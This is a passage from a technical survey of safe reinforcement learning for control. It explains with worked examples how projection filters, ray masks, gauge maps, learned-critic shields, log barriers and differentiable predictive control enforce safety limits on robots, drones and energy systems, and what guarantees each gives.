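The filter leaves a safe action unchanged and moves an unsafe one to the closest point on the boundary of the safe set. That point is unique if the set is convex. Walter and colleagues get a convex set by linearising the dynamics and enclosing the remaining error and the disturbances in a zonotope. The projection is then a quadratic program.

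*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) made such a projection the last layer of a policy network for heating a building and controlling solar inverters. Earlier energy controllers often clipped unsafe actions after the network had chosen them, without accounting for the clipping during training.

### Differentiating the projection

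The solver finds $a_s$ by repeated approximation. Backpropagating through every iteration would use a lot of memory, so the training program uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the equations that the finished solution satisfies. For a single flat limit $n^\top u \le b$ with multiplier λ, these are

$$a_s - a + \lambda n = 0, \qquad \lambda\,(n^\top a_s - b) = 0.$$

The first equation balances the pull towards the proposal against the push of the limit. According to the second, either the limit is inactive and λ is zero, or $a_s$ lies exactly on the boundary. Both equations must still hold after a small change $da$ in the proposal, which gives

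$$da_s - da + n\,d\lambda = 0, \qquad (n^\top a_s - b)\,d\lambda + \lambda\,n^\top da_s = 0.$$

Now take the safe set $a_1 \le 1$ and the proposal (2, 1). The closest safe action is (1, 1), and λ is 1. Since $a_s$ is on the boundary, the first term of the second equation vanishes, so the first coordinate of $da_s$ must be zero. The second coordinate of $n$ is zero, so the second coordinate of $da_s$ equals that of $da$. The Jacobian is therefore

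$$\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can check this by moving the proposal. The proposal (2.1, 1) still projects to (1, 1), while (2, 1.1) projects to (1, 1.1).

For several limits, or curved ones, Gros and colleagues derive the general formula

$$\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a} = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top.$$

The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that point along the boundary, and $H$ is the identity matrix plus a term for the boundary's curvature. When the limits are flat, the formula reduces to $NN^\top$, which is diag(0, 1) in the example. If the safe set is instead a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is (2, 0), the Jacobian is diag(0, ½), because moving the proposal sideways by 0.1 moves the closest point on the circle by about 0.05. The formula requires that the active limits have linearly independent gradients and that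 the solution be a strict minimum.

### How the gradient gets lost

Suppose the best action is (0.5, 0), well inside the safe set, and the reward is $-(a_1-0.5)^2 - a_2^2$. At the executed action (1, 1), the reward gradient is (−1, −2), so both coordinates should fall. Multiplying by the Jacobian turns this into (0, −2). Training then brings the second coordinate to 0, but the first coordinate of the proposal stays at 2, so the executed action converges to (1, 0).

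More of the gradient is lost at a corner, where two limits meet. If $a_2 \le 1$ is a second limit and the policy proposes (2, 2), the projection is (1, 1) and the Jacobian is zero in both directions. In a system with only one action variable, every correction removes the whole gradient.

The usual repair is to add a penalty on the correction distance to the training loss, as Chen and colleagues do:

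$$\text{loss} = -r + c_d\,\lVert a_s - a\rVert^2.$$

In the example, the penalty's gradient with respect to the proposal is $(2c_d, 0)$, which points in the direction that the projection removed. With $c_d = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.5, the first update lowers $a_1$ from 2 to 1.9, and each later update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the boundary.

The penalty shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches the boundary of the safe set and stays zero inside, so by itself it brings the proposal only to the edge. But policies usually explore with random noise, and near the edge some proposals fall inside the set. There the Jacobian is the identity, so the reward gradient can move the action towards 0.5. Walter and colleagues advise choosing $c_d$ small enough that the task still dominates the loss but large enough to move the proposal.

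### The ray mask

The ray mask keeps some gradient in every direction. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues introduced it for PPO in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), as a way to confine exploration to the useful part of the action set. It pulls actions along a straight line towards the centre $c$ of the safe action set, including actions that are already safe:

$$a_s = c + \omega\,\lambda_{\text{safe}}\,d, \qquad \omega = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

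Here $d$ is the unit vector from the centre towards the proposal, and $\lambda_a$ is the proposal's distance from the centre. Along $d$, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the distance to the machine's limits. A proposal three-quarters of the way to the machine's limits ends up three-quarters of the way to the edge of the safe set.

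If the machine accepts values from −3 to 3 in each coordinate, the safe set $a_1 \le 1$ has its centre at (−1, 0). The line from there through the proposal (2, 1) crosses the safe edge at (1, 0.67) and reaches the machine's limit at (3, 1.33), so ω is 0.75 and the ray mask returns (0.5, 0.5). Near this proposal, the mask halves every distance from the centre, so its Jacobian is diag(½, ½), which halves the gradient without changing its direction.

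The drawback is that the mask also changes safe proposals. It moves (0, 0) to (−0.5, 0), for instance. Walter and colleagues therefore designed a hyperbolic version with

$$\omega = \frac{\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}{\tanh(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\text{safe}})},$$

which hardly moves most safe actions and places unsafe ones near the boundary. The table compares the filters on the same two proposals. The last column shows how much of the gradient along the direction of the correction survives when the proposal is (2, 1).

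| Filter | Unsafe proposal (2, 1) becomes | Safe proposal (0, 0) becomes | Gradient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary projection | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0% |
| Ray mask | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | 50% |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | (0.88, 0.63) | (−0.04, 0) | 19% |

Another variant, called passthrough, applies the ray mask in the simulation but uses the identity matrix in place of its Jacobian. This is faster and doesn't weaken the gradient. But if the action with the highest reward is unsafe, training converges to the point where the line from the centre to that action crosses the safe boundary. Another safe action may have a higher reward.

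### The gauge map

A closely related filter comes from power systems. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, wanted to keep the frequency of an electricity grid within limits without solving an optimisation problem at every step. Their network outputs a virtual action $v$ whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1, and the gauge map stretches this box onto the safe action set:

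$$a_s = c + \frac{\lVert v\rVert_\infty}{\gamma(v)}\,v, \qquad \gamma(v) = \max_i \frac{f_i^\top v}{g_i}.$$

The norm $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest coordinate of $v$ in absolute value. The inequalities $f_i^\top w \le g_i$ describe the safe set with an interior point $c$ as the origin, and $\gamma(v)$ is the factor by which that set must be scaled to put $v$ on its boundary. Tabas and Zhang take $c$ from a simple linear controller known to be safe.

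With the safe set above and $c = (-1, 0)$, the virtual action (0.8, 0.4) has $\gamma = 0.4$. The map doubles the virtual action and adds $c$, which gives the safe action (0.6, 0.8). Every virtual action corresponds to exactly one safe action, so no direction of the gradient disappears. The calculation only requires taking the maximum of a short list.

In a simulated grid with nine connection points, the resulting policy was cheaper to run than a robust linear controller with the same safety guarantee. It also outperformed a policy trained with penalties for violations.

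### Filters tested with first-order training

Walter and colleagues were the first to study provably safe filters with first-order gradients. They require a filter to map every action to a safe one and to have at least a generalised derivative everywhere, which rules out jumps. Ideally, it would also be smooth with a full-rank Jacobian, intervene rarely and run quickly. The two basic filters, projection and the ray mask, each lack some of these properties. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged but loses gradient, while the ray mask keeps the gradient but intervenes constantly and takes longer to compute.

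Besides the household energy system, the experiments included two balancing tasks: a pendulum controlled only by torque, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover near its starting point without tilting more than 15°. Both tasks had random disturbances and used a robust control invariant set as the safe states. Each combination of algorithm and filter ran with ten random seeds. The settings were tuned without filters, which puts the filtered runs at a slight disadvantage.

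The table gives the average return, excluding runs that got stuck. Returns closer to zero are better. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs got stuck. The third algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Task | Filter | SHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None | −8 (1) | −596 (0) | −14 (0) |
| Pendulum | Projection | −8 (2) | −10 (0) | −1,083 (0) |
| Pendulum | Ray mask | −8 (0) | −12 (0) | −424 (0) |
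| Drone | None | −157 (0) | −1,710 (0) | −1,046 (0) |
| Drone | Projection | −333 (0) | −402 (0) | −338 (0) |
| Drone | Ray mask | −251 (0) | −379 (0) | −377 (0) |
| Energy | None | −114,164 (1) | −2,739 (2) | −5,225 (0) |
| Energy | Projection | −89,167 (0) | −2,293 (3) | −150,179 (0) |
| Energy | Ray mask | −8,793 (0) | −339,006 (0) | −1,843 (0) |

The pendulum has only one action variable, so a correction by the basic projection removes the entire gradient, and this left two SHAC runs stuck. On the drone, both basic filters made SHAC's final policy worse. SHAC still had the best average with each filter, but with projection its lead over SAC was far smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

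The filters helped PPO greatly in the balancing tasks. Staying safe in these tasks is nearly the same as doing them well, so the filters guide exploration towards good actions. SAC did badly on the filtered pendulum, possibly because it relies on the probability of each chosen action and did not account for the filter sometimes carrying out a different one.

Sampling-based methods performed best on the energy task with either filter. The ray mask still helped SHAC on that task, perhaps because the mask's weaker gradients made training more stable.

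### The modified filters

Walter and colleagues then tested SHAC with the repairs. The table shows how many of ten runs got stuck.

| Filter | Pendulum | Drone | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection with distance penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask with distance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask with passthrough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
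| Hyperbolic ray mask with distance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the distance penalty, projection performed about as well as unfiltered training. The runs that still got stuck had more corrections than the others, which suggests that the penalty was too weak, but there was no time to try a stronger one. The penalty helped less with the ordinary ray mask, where it also pulls safe proposals towards the centre.

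The hyperbolic ray mask with a distance penalty performed best of all the filters on the drone. Without the penalty, the mask was clearly worse than projection on the balancing tasks, which is consistent with how little of the gradient it keeps. Passthrough matched unfiltered training on the drone, but its gradient can point the wrong way on the energy task, where the most rewarding action is sometimes unsafe.

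The ray mask's performance also depends on the choice of centre for the safe set. When the program has to derive the set from the dynamics, the centre is unknown. The program can fit the largest possible zonotope inside the set and use its centre, or it can project the proposed action onto the set, continue in a straight line to the far side and take the midpoint. The second method takes less computation and leaves safe actions unchanged, but with it the ray mask scored −432 instead of −251 on the drone and −79,594 instead of −8,793 on the energy task. For learning, a smooth map seems to matter more than intervening rarely.

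### What the filter costs

Over 10,000 steps on the pendulum, SHAC took 5.1 times as long with projection as without a filter, and 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. PPO and SAC took between 4.5 and 8.1 times as long with a filter. SHAC converged in 12,800 steps without a filter, but needed 23,360 with projection and 27,392 with the ray mask. Multiplying the increases in time per step and number of steps gives roughly nine times the computing time to converge with projection and 21 times with the ray mask.

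Walter and colleagues used general-purpose optimisation software, and a custom solver could be much faster. The ray mask also needs far less computation when the safe action set and its centre are known in advance.

If a policy trains only in simulation, an alternative is to train it without a filter and add one before deployment. This can fail for the reason given at the start of this section, but the experiments don't measure how much worse the policy would perform on these tasks.

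### Part of the policy or part of the environment?

PPO and SAC don't need the filter's Jacobian, because they can treat the filter as one more unknown feature of the world. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare this arrangement with one in which the filter belongs to the policy and training differentiates it. They study actor-critic methods that learn from samples and don't differentiate the simulator. (In SHAC the choice is only a matter of naming, since the chain rule has to cross the filter either way.)

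The best achievable return is provably the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so a policy in a filtered environment can produce any behaviour that a filtered policy can.

For some algorithms, training is also identical under the two arrangements. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) chooses actions at random, and its critic estimates only the value of states. Its update changes the probability of the *proposed* action, so it doesn't involve the filter's Jacobian. In the experiments, the basic versions of the two arrangements therefore gave the same returns to the last digit.

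The difference appears when the policy is deterministic and the critic also takes the action as an input. Projection sends the proposals (1.5, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) all to (1, 1), so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic gives the three proposals the same value, so it is flat in the first coordinate. With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions and can have a useful slope at (1, 1), but the projection's Jacobian multiplies that slope by zero.

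The problem may be less severe with a learned critic. A neural network fitted to data is rarely exactly flat, and a slight slope may be enough to guide the policy back, whereas the zero in the Jacobian is exact and affects every update.

The remedy also depends on where the filter is placed. When it is in the environment, engineers usually subtract the squared correction distance from the reward, so the critic learns the long-term consequences of relying on the filter. When it is in the policy, the distance penalty described earlier covers only the present step and falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties from the proposed action. Because these predictions cover later steps, they can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

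The deterministic experiments used TD3, a standard actor-critic method, on the pendulum, a drone, a point robot navigating around three obstacles, and the household energy system with a differently scaled reward. The table gives average returns from seven training runs, each tested on ten seeds. For the repaired versions, it gives the result with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalised reward | Policy | Policy, distance penalty | Policy, penalty critic |
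|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, placing the filter in the environment works better on every task except the pendulum. With repairs, at least one version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised environment in each statistical comparison. Picking the best of four weights somewhat overstates how well the repaired versions perform, and the wrong weight can substantially reduce the return. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 in the reward lowered it to −45.5.

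The penalty critic performed better in tasks such as balancing, where the best action lies inside the safe set. The simpler distance penalty performed better in the navigation task, where the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe set and moving further inside has no benefit.

Training took between 3.6 and 12.3 times as long with a differentiated filter as with the filter left in the environment. It was slowest on the drone and the energy system. For a sampling-based method, it therefore makes sense to start with the filter in the environment and differentiate it only if the policy keeps relying on the corrections.

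### A shield built from a learned safety critic

The filters described so far need a precomputed safe set. Ju and colleagues' filter for a four-legged robot instead uses their learned safety critic, the network that predicts whether the robot will stay upright over the next steps. The filter limits how quickly the critic's score can fall from one step to the next, much like a control barrier function.

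The score is a complicated function of the action, so the filter approximates it by a straight line around the proposal. If $g$ is the slope of the score with respect to the action, the requirement becomes a single inequality, $g^\top u \ge b$. The closest action that satisfies it has a formula, and no solver is necessary:

$$a_s = a + \frac{\max(0,\; b - g^\top a)}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\mu}\; g.$$

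The critic is an ensemble of five networks, and σ measures how much their predictions disagree. The filter relaxes the requirement when the networks disagree, but less so for larger values of the constant μ, which is set to 1,000.

The limit $a_1 \le 1$ corresponds to $g = (-1, 0)$ and $b = -1$. If the networks agree, σ is zero and the formula turns (2, 1) into (1, 1), as boundary projection does. If the critic is nearly flat, with $g = (-0.01, 0)$ and $b = -0.01$, the limit is the same, but a σ of 0.3 reduces the correction from 1 to 0.53, and the robot carries out (1.47, 1), which is unsafe. Relaxing the limit prevents large corrections based on a doubtful prediction, but it also weakens the filter in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most.

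The formula is differentiable, and with $g$ held constant its Jacobian is

$$I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\mu}.$$

When σ is zero, this is diag(0, 1) in the example, so the shield loses the same gradient as projection. Ju and colleagues add an "anticipation loss" to PPO that penalises the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filtered one, which is essentially the same as the distance penalty.

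A simulated Unitree Go2 was trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions and with sudden pushes. Ordinary PPO began to fail even when the action errors were rare. The shielded policy succeeded most often overall, ahead of a version with a learned one-step barrier function.

An alternative version of the shield differentiates the simulator to calculate how an action changes the next state's score. It did worse than the main version when the robot was pushed. In one run on uneven ground, the simulator's standard model predicted that the score would drop to about 0.5 when it stayed near 1, and the shield made unnecessary corrections. The main version avoids this by learning the effect of each action directly from recorded transitions.

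### Which guarantees survive learning

A safety filter outputs an action in the safe set even if the policy is badly trained or the Jacobian is wrong, as it deliberately is with passthrough. The guarantee therefore depends only on whether that set is correct.

**A calculated set with a bounded error** keeps the full guarantee. Tabas and Zhang assume linear dynamics and count everything else, including the error of the linear model, as a disturbance within fixed bounds. Their guarantee holds on the real grid as long as the disturbance stays within those bounds. Fitting the model to data need not weaken the guarantee if the bounds cover everything the machine might do. If the bounds are only statistical, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

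An approximate safe set without an error bound does not guarantee safety, even if the filter enforces it exactly. Chen and colleagues build their safe sets from simplified models and forecasts of the weather and other disturbances. Their inverter controller started from random weights and still had no voltage violations in a simulated week of one-second steps, while a conventional strategy exceeded the voltage limit 22% of the time. In the building, the temperature mostly stayed within its limits, except when the heating was already at its maximum or minimum.

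**A learned critic** gives no guarantee either. The critic can be wrong, the straight-line approximation adds error, and the ensemble's disagreement can relax the requirement. The formula also ignores the limits of the robot's motors, so it may produce an action the robot can't carry out. In tests with pushes, the critic of Ju and colleagues classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's reported overall accuracy of only about 60%, so the critic may be less reliable than they indicate.

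An engineer can use a learned critic to guard against falls, which no formula describes well, and a calculated safe set to enforce limits such as joint angles. The filter based on the safe set has to run last, because a later correction based on the critic could push the action back out of the set.

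## Optimal-control methods that differentiate a known model

When an engineer knows the equations of motion and can write every limit as a formula, the training objective can include those limits at each step of a rollout. Two methods do this using optimal control, the branch of control theory that looks for the best way to steer a system by a chosen measure. *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Mou and Pappas, 2021) starts from a solution within the limits and uses a logarithmic barrier to keep it there. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2020) lets the policy break the limits during training and penalises each violation.

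### The logarithmic barrier

A logarithmic barrier adds the term $-\gamma \ln d$ to the cost, where $d$ is the distance to the limit and $\gamma$ is a small positive number (not the discount factor). The term has little effect far from the limit but grows without bound as $d$ approaches zero, so the lowest-cost solution never touches the limit.

Take the cart with its target at 2 m and its limit at 1 m, and let the program choose the stopping position $x$ directly. It minimises

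$$(2-x)^2 - \gamma\ln(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2(2-x)(1-x) = \gamma.$$

| γ | Stopping position | Distance to the limit | Slope of the barrier, γ/(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 m | 36.6 cm | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 m | 4.8 cm | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.9950 m | 0.5 cm | 2.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 m | 0.05 cm | 2.00 |

The cart stops short of the limit for every γ. The slope in the last column acts as a penalty weight and approaches 2, which the Lagrange multiplier reached only after several violations.

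In exchange, the barrier requires short steps and a starting point inside the limit. At 0.9 m with γ = 0.01, the slope of the cost is −2.1, so a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 takes the cart to 1.11 m, where the logarithm is undefined. The curvature at the solution is about 4/γ, so if γ is divided by ten, steps near the limit must be about ten times shorter. It therefore helps to start with a large γ and reduce it in stages.

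A control barrier function restricts the next action, whereas a logarithmic barrier raises the cost of a whole trajectory. A car 8 m from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s will crash in about a second, and the logarithmic barrier rules out any trajectory long enough to include the crash by giving it infinite cost. According to Jin and colleagues, control barrier functions mostly suit limits on the state, while their method also covers limits that involve both state and action or that add up over a trajectory.

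### A problem with two levels

Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming (Safe PDP) solves a problem with an inner and an outer level. The inner level finds the cheapest trajectory $\xi_\theta$, consisting of all the states and actions, for given parameters θ:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_t \ell(s_t,a_t,\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t,\theta), \quad g(s_t,a_t,\theta)\le 0.$$

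Here ℓ is the task cost of a step and $g$ is negative inside the limit. The outer level adjusts θ to minimise a loss $L(\xi_\theta)$, subject to its own limits $G_i(\xi_\theta)\le 0$. For example, θ might contain a rocket's unknown mass and the weights in its landing cost. $L$ would then measure how far the computed landing is from a recorded one.

Gradient descent on θ requires the derivative of the whole trajectory, $d\xi_\theta/d\theta$. Because $\xi_\theta$ solves an optimisation problem, the program computes this derivative by implicit differentiation, as it does for a safety filter.

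### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The cart shows how this works. Let its target position $z$ be adjustable, so that the inner problem minimises $(z-x)^2-\gamma\ln(1-x)$. At the solution,

$$-2(z-x)+\frac{\gamma}{1-x}=0.$$

This equation must still hold after a small change in $z$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dx}{dz}=\frac{2}{2+\gamma/(1-x)^2}.$$

With a hard limit, the cart follows the target up to 1 m and then stays there, so the derivative of the cart's position with respect to the target's jumps from 1 to 0. The barrier smooths this jump. For γ = 0.01, the derivative is 0.98 with the target at 0.5 m, exactly 0.5 at 1 m and 0.005 at 2 m.

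For a trajectory of many steps, the optimality conditions come from Pontryagin's principle, a standard result in optimal control. It assigns each state a vector called the costate, which measures how a small change in that state affects the remaining cost. The vector $p_t$ in backpropagation through time has the same role for reward. Differentiating the conditions gives linear equations for $ds_t/d\theta$ and $da_t/d\theta$. These equations are also the optimality conditions of another control problem, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. A standard solver handles that problem in time proportional to the number of steps $T$. Jin and colleagues compare this method with two general-purpose tools whose computing time grows at least as fast as $T^2$.

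### The three theorems

All three theorems need the trajectory to be a strict local minimum, the active limits to have linearly independent gradients, and every active limit to have a positive multiplier. The last condition fails for the cart when its target is exactly at 1 m.

1. **Exact derivative.** Under these conditions, the derivative of the constrained trajectory exists and is the unique solution of the linear-quadratic problem.
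2. **Barrier approximation.** For small enough γ, the trajectory computed with barriers lies strictly inside every inequality limit. As γ goes to zero, both the trajectory and its derivative converge to the exact ones.
3. **Outer level.** A second barrier, with its own parameter ε, handles the limits $G_i$. For small γ and ε, the resulting θ satisfies these limits strictly and converges to the true solution. All parameters in some neighbourhood of it are safe as well.

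The third theorem guarantees safety only in a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size is unknown, although Jin and colleagues describe the whole optimisation as safe. Outside that neighbourhood, safety depends on the barrier and on steps too short to jump across it. Equality constraints have no interior, so the method adds a quadratic penalty for them and satisfies them only approximately.

Jin and colleagues measured the approximation's error and computing time on a pole balanced on a cart. The approximate trajectory differed from the exact one by 51.9% at γ = 1, 1.6% at γ = 0.01 and 0.018% at γ = 0.0001. Computing it took 23, 35 and 38 milliseconds respectively, compared with 62 milliseconds for the original constrained problem.

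### Optimising a policy from a safe start

When θ contains the weights of a policy network, the policy already determines each action and the inner problem disappears. The program then minimises

$$\sum_t \ell(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_t \ln\big(-g(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad a_t=\pi_\theta(s_t).$$

The trajectory's derivative comes from the same forward recursion that first-order training uses.

The starting policy must be safe, or the logarithm is undefined. CGPO can recover from a policy that stops the cart at 1.28 m, but Safe PDP can't start from that policy. Jin and colleagues therefore first trained each network to imitate one safe trajectory, which didn't have to perform well.

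The experiments used plain gradient descent, with a step size of about 0.001, to optimise policies for a pole on a cart, a two-jointed robot arm and a drone. In the plotted runs, no intermediate policy broke a limit, while training without limits produced violations. This comparison is weak because the unconstrained objective did nothing to discourage violations. For the arm and the drone, the plotted limits applied to the control inputs, and a network with a bounded output layer would satisfy those from the start. The formulation also uses a single starting state, so a policy that is safe from that state could still be unsafe from another.

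### Planning and learning from demonstrations

For motion planning, Jin and colleagues replaced the policy with a polynomial that gives the action as a function of time. They compared Safe PDP with ALTRO, an established trajectory optimiser, on tasks that included landing a rocket with limits on its thrust and tilt. Both methods ended with plans that met the limits, but ALTRO's intermediate plans sometimes broke them. These violations matter mainly when the plan is not computed in advance and the computer may run out of time and have to use its latest plan.

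Learning from demonstrations uses both levels of the method. The program had to learn the dynamics, limits and cost function together from two simulated demonstrations per system. The exact derivative from the first theorem made training unstable, because limits switched between active and inactive and numerical error made it hard to tell which were active. With barriers, the loss fell close to zero. On the pole task, an earlier version of the method without limits ended with a loss of 524, compared with 7.4 for Safe PDP. Safe PDP took twice as long as the earlier version to compute each trajectory, but about the same time to differentiate it.

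### Differentiable predictive control

Ordinary model predictive control works online, solving a new optimisation problem at every control step. Differentiable predictive control (DPC) moves this work into training. The version of Drgoňa and colleagues assumes linear dynamics and proceeds as follows:

1. The program samples starting states, targets and limits. The policy network receives the targets and limits as inputs, so one network can serve a range of them.
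2. It runs the policy through the model for $N$ steps from each sampled start.
3. It computes the loss, which for a single limit $g\le 0$ is

$$\frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(\ell(s_k^i,a_k^i)+Q\,\max\big(0,\,g(s_k^i,a_k^i)\big)^2\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of samples and $Q$ the penalty weight.

4. It backpropagates through the rollouts and updates the network.

Once trained, a differentiable predictive control (DPC) policy makes each decision in one pass through its network. An older approach trains a network to imitate an online solver, which requires computing the solver's solutions first. With 5,000 samples on a model aircraft, Drgoňa and colleagues needed about 11 minutes for DPC and 32 for imitation.

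The squared penalty is zero inside the limit, so training can start from any policy. But it also has no slope at the limit itself, so the cart stops slightly beyond it, at

$$x = 1+\frac{1}{1+Q}.$$

This is 1.09 m for $Q=10$ and 1.01 m for $Q=100$. Drgoňa and colleagues acknowledge that penalties don't guarantee that the limits are met. Penalties are still common, and *SD-DPC* (2026) also relies only on them to enforce the limits in practice. *Learning to Solve Parametric Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2025) lists Lagrange multipliers and barriers as alternatives, and extends DPC to policies that output both discrete and continuous decisions.

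### Compared with solving a problem at every step

Drgoňa and colleagues timed trained policies against online solvers on two simulated problems. All times are in milliseconds.

| Problem | DPC, mean | DPC, worst | Online solver, mean | Online solver, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with 12 state variables, 10-step plan | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 95.7 |
| Avoiding an obstacle of variable shape, 20-step plan | 3.5 | 7.0 | 135.3 | 214.4 |

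The worst-case planning time matters most for safety. Tan and colleagues' drone chooses an action every 30 milliseconds, so a plan that takes 95.7 milliseconds would arrive three steps late. Some of the difference on the drone problem may come from the general-purpose modelling software they used to call the solver.

Explicit predictive control also avoids online optimisation, by computing the solution for every possible state in advance and storing it as a table of regions. On a building-heating problem, it was faster than DPC with a one-step plan. With an eight-step plan, the table used 459 megabytes and a lookup took almost ten seconds on average, while the DPC network used 22 kilobytes and took 2 milliseconds.

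In the same building, with random disturbances and errors in the model, the DPC policy never broke the temperature limits, while online predictive control did, even in a version designed for disturbances. But the DPC policy used about a third more energy. Drgoňa and colleagues suggest that training on the average over many situations made it more cautious, so the result doesn't show that DPC handles disturbances better for the same energy use.

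### An industrial motor drive

In *Towards Industrial Application*, Li, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran DPC on a Danfoss motor drive. The controller regulates the motor's current by setting voltages, and such controllers may have only tens of microseconds for each decision. During training, the network outputs five future pairs of voltages, and the program uses the motor's equations to predict the resulting current and measures how closely it follows the target. Only the first pair is needed on the drive, so the deployed network has just 92 weights and biases.

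The controller runs in 3.5 microseconds, 79% less than predictive control, which implies about 17 microseconds for the latter. The comparison is demanding because Li and colleagues had already worked out the predictive controller's solution as a formula, so it needed no iterative solver. The two controllers performed about equally well under changes in load and with errors in the motor's assumed inductance. These tests measured control performance, so they are better evidence of speed than of safety.

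### Guarantees from sampled rollouts

Drgoňa and colleagues check a finished DPC policy by simulating it from $m$ random starting states. If a share $\hat\mu$ of the rollouts is safe, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

$$\text{true safe share} \;\ge\; \hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. They used 7,000 rollouts. At 99% confidence, the square root is then 0.019, so even a perfect record supports a safe share of only about 98%. The best reported bound for DPC was 97.9%.

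The procedure has two weaknesses that the paper doesn't discuss. The score $\hat\mu$ averages the share of rollouts that stay within the limits and the share that end near the target. If every rollout ends near the target but 4% break a limit, the score is 98%, although only 96% pass both tests. The published algorithm also evaluates the policy from the same starting states used for training, but the inequality requires new ones. An engineer can fix both problems by drawing new starting states and counting only the rollouts that pass both tests.

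### A guarantee for every starting state

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, aim for a guarantee without exceptions or an online filter. Suppose the trained policy satisfies the condition for a control barrier function at a sampled state with a margin $r$ to spare. If this margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the condition also holds everywhere within a radius of

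$$\frac{r}{K}$$

around the sample. When such balls cover all the safe states that the system can reach, the policy is safe from every one of them.

Wu and Drgoňa prove that a finite number of samples is enough, but the number can be enormous. With $r=0.1$ and $K=10$, the radius is 0.01, so covering a unit square takes at least 3,200 samples. Covering the drone's thirteen-dimensional state space takes about 10²⁶ samples, as many as there are points in the grid for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The proof also keeps the old balls as it adds new ones, but retraining on more samples changes the policy and can shrink the old balls.

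Their training procedure is useful even without a complete cover. It begins with soft penalties, which work from an unsafe start, and strictly enforces the barrier condition only once the policy is nearly safe. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of training samples grew.

### Safety during training and at deployment

| Method | During training | At deployment, if the model is exact |
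|---|---|---|
| Safe PDP for policies | Limits hold near the solution; elsewhere only if steps are short enough | Limits hold from the starting state used in training |
| DPC with penalties | No guarantee | Limits hold for a minimum share of starting states, with a chosen confidence |
| DPC with the cover of Wu and Drgoňa | No guarantee | Limits hold from every covered state |
| Online predictive control | No policy to train | Limits hold if each plan ends in a control invariant set and the solver finishes in time |

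Safe PDP enforces constraints during training, which matters mainly on a physical machine. But a model of a physical machine is never exact, and Jin and colleagues say their method isn't suited to worst-case disturbances. In their policy experiments, they fitted the equations of motion to demonstrations, so the policies were safe only in the fitted model.

Online predictive control also has the advantage that its solver can detect when no safe plan exists and trigger an emergency stop, whereas a policy network outputs an action in every state, including states far from its training samples. A safety filter can provide the missing check but requires some online computation. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) describes a filter that builds its safe set from DPC's own training trajectories,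 but notes that the construction relies on assumptions that aren't rigorous in general.

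## When the model has to be learned

Most of the methods so far rely on known equations of motion. If there are none, or the robot sees its surroundings only through a camera, an engineer can fit a neural network or a Gaussian process to recorded data and differentiate the fitted model, as Dai and colleagues do in the world-model version of CGPO. The model's predictions and derivatives then both contain errors, which training can turn into unsafe behaviour.

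### Accurate predictions, inaccurate derivatives

Suppose the cart from the earlier examples moves to $x + 0.5u$ when its speed is $u$, and a fitted network predicts

$$x + 0.5u + 0.01\sin(100u).$$

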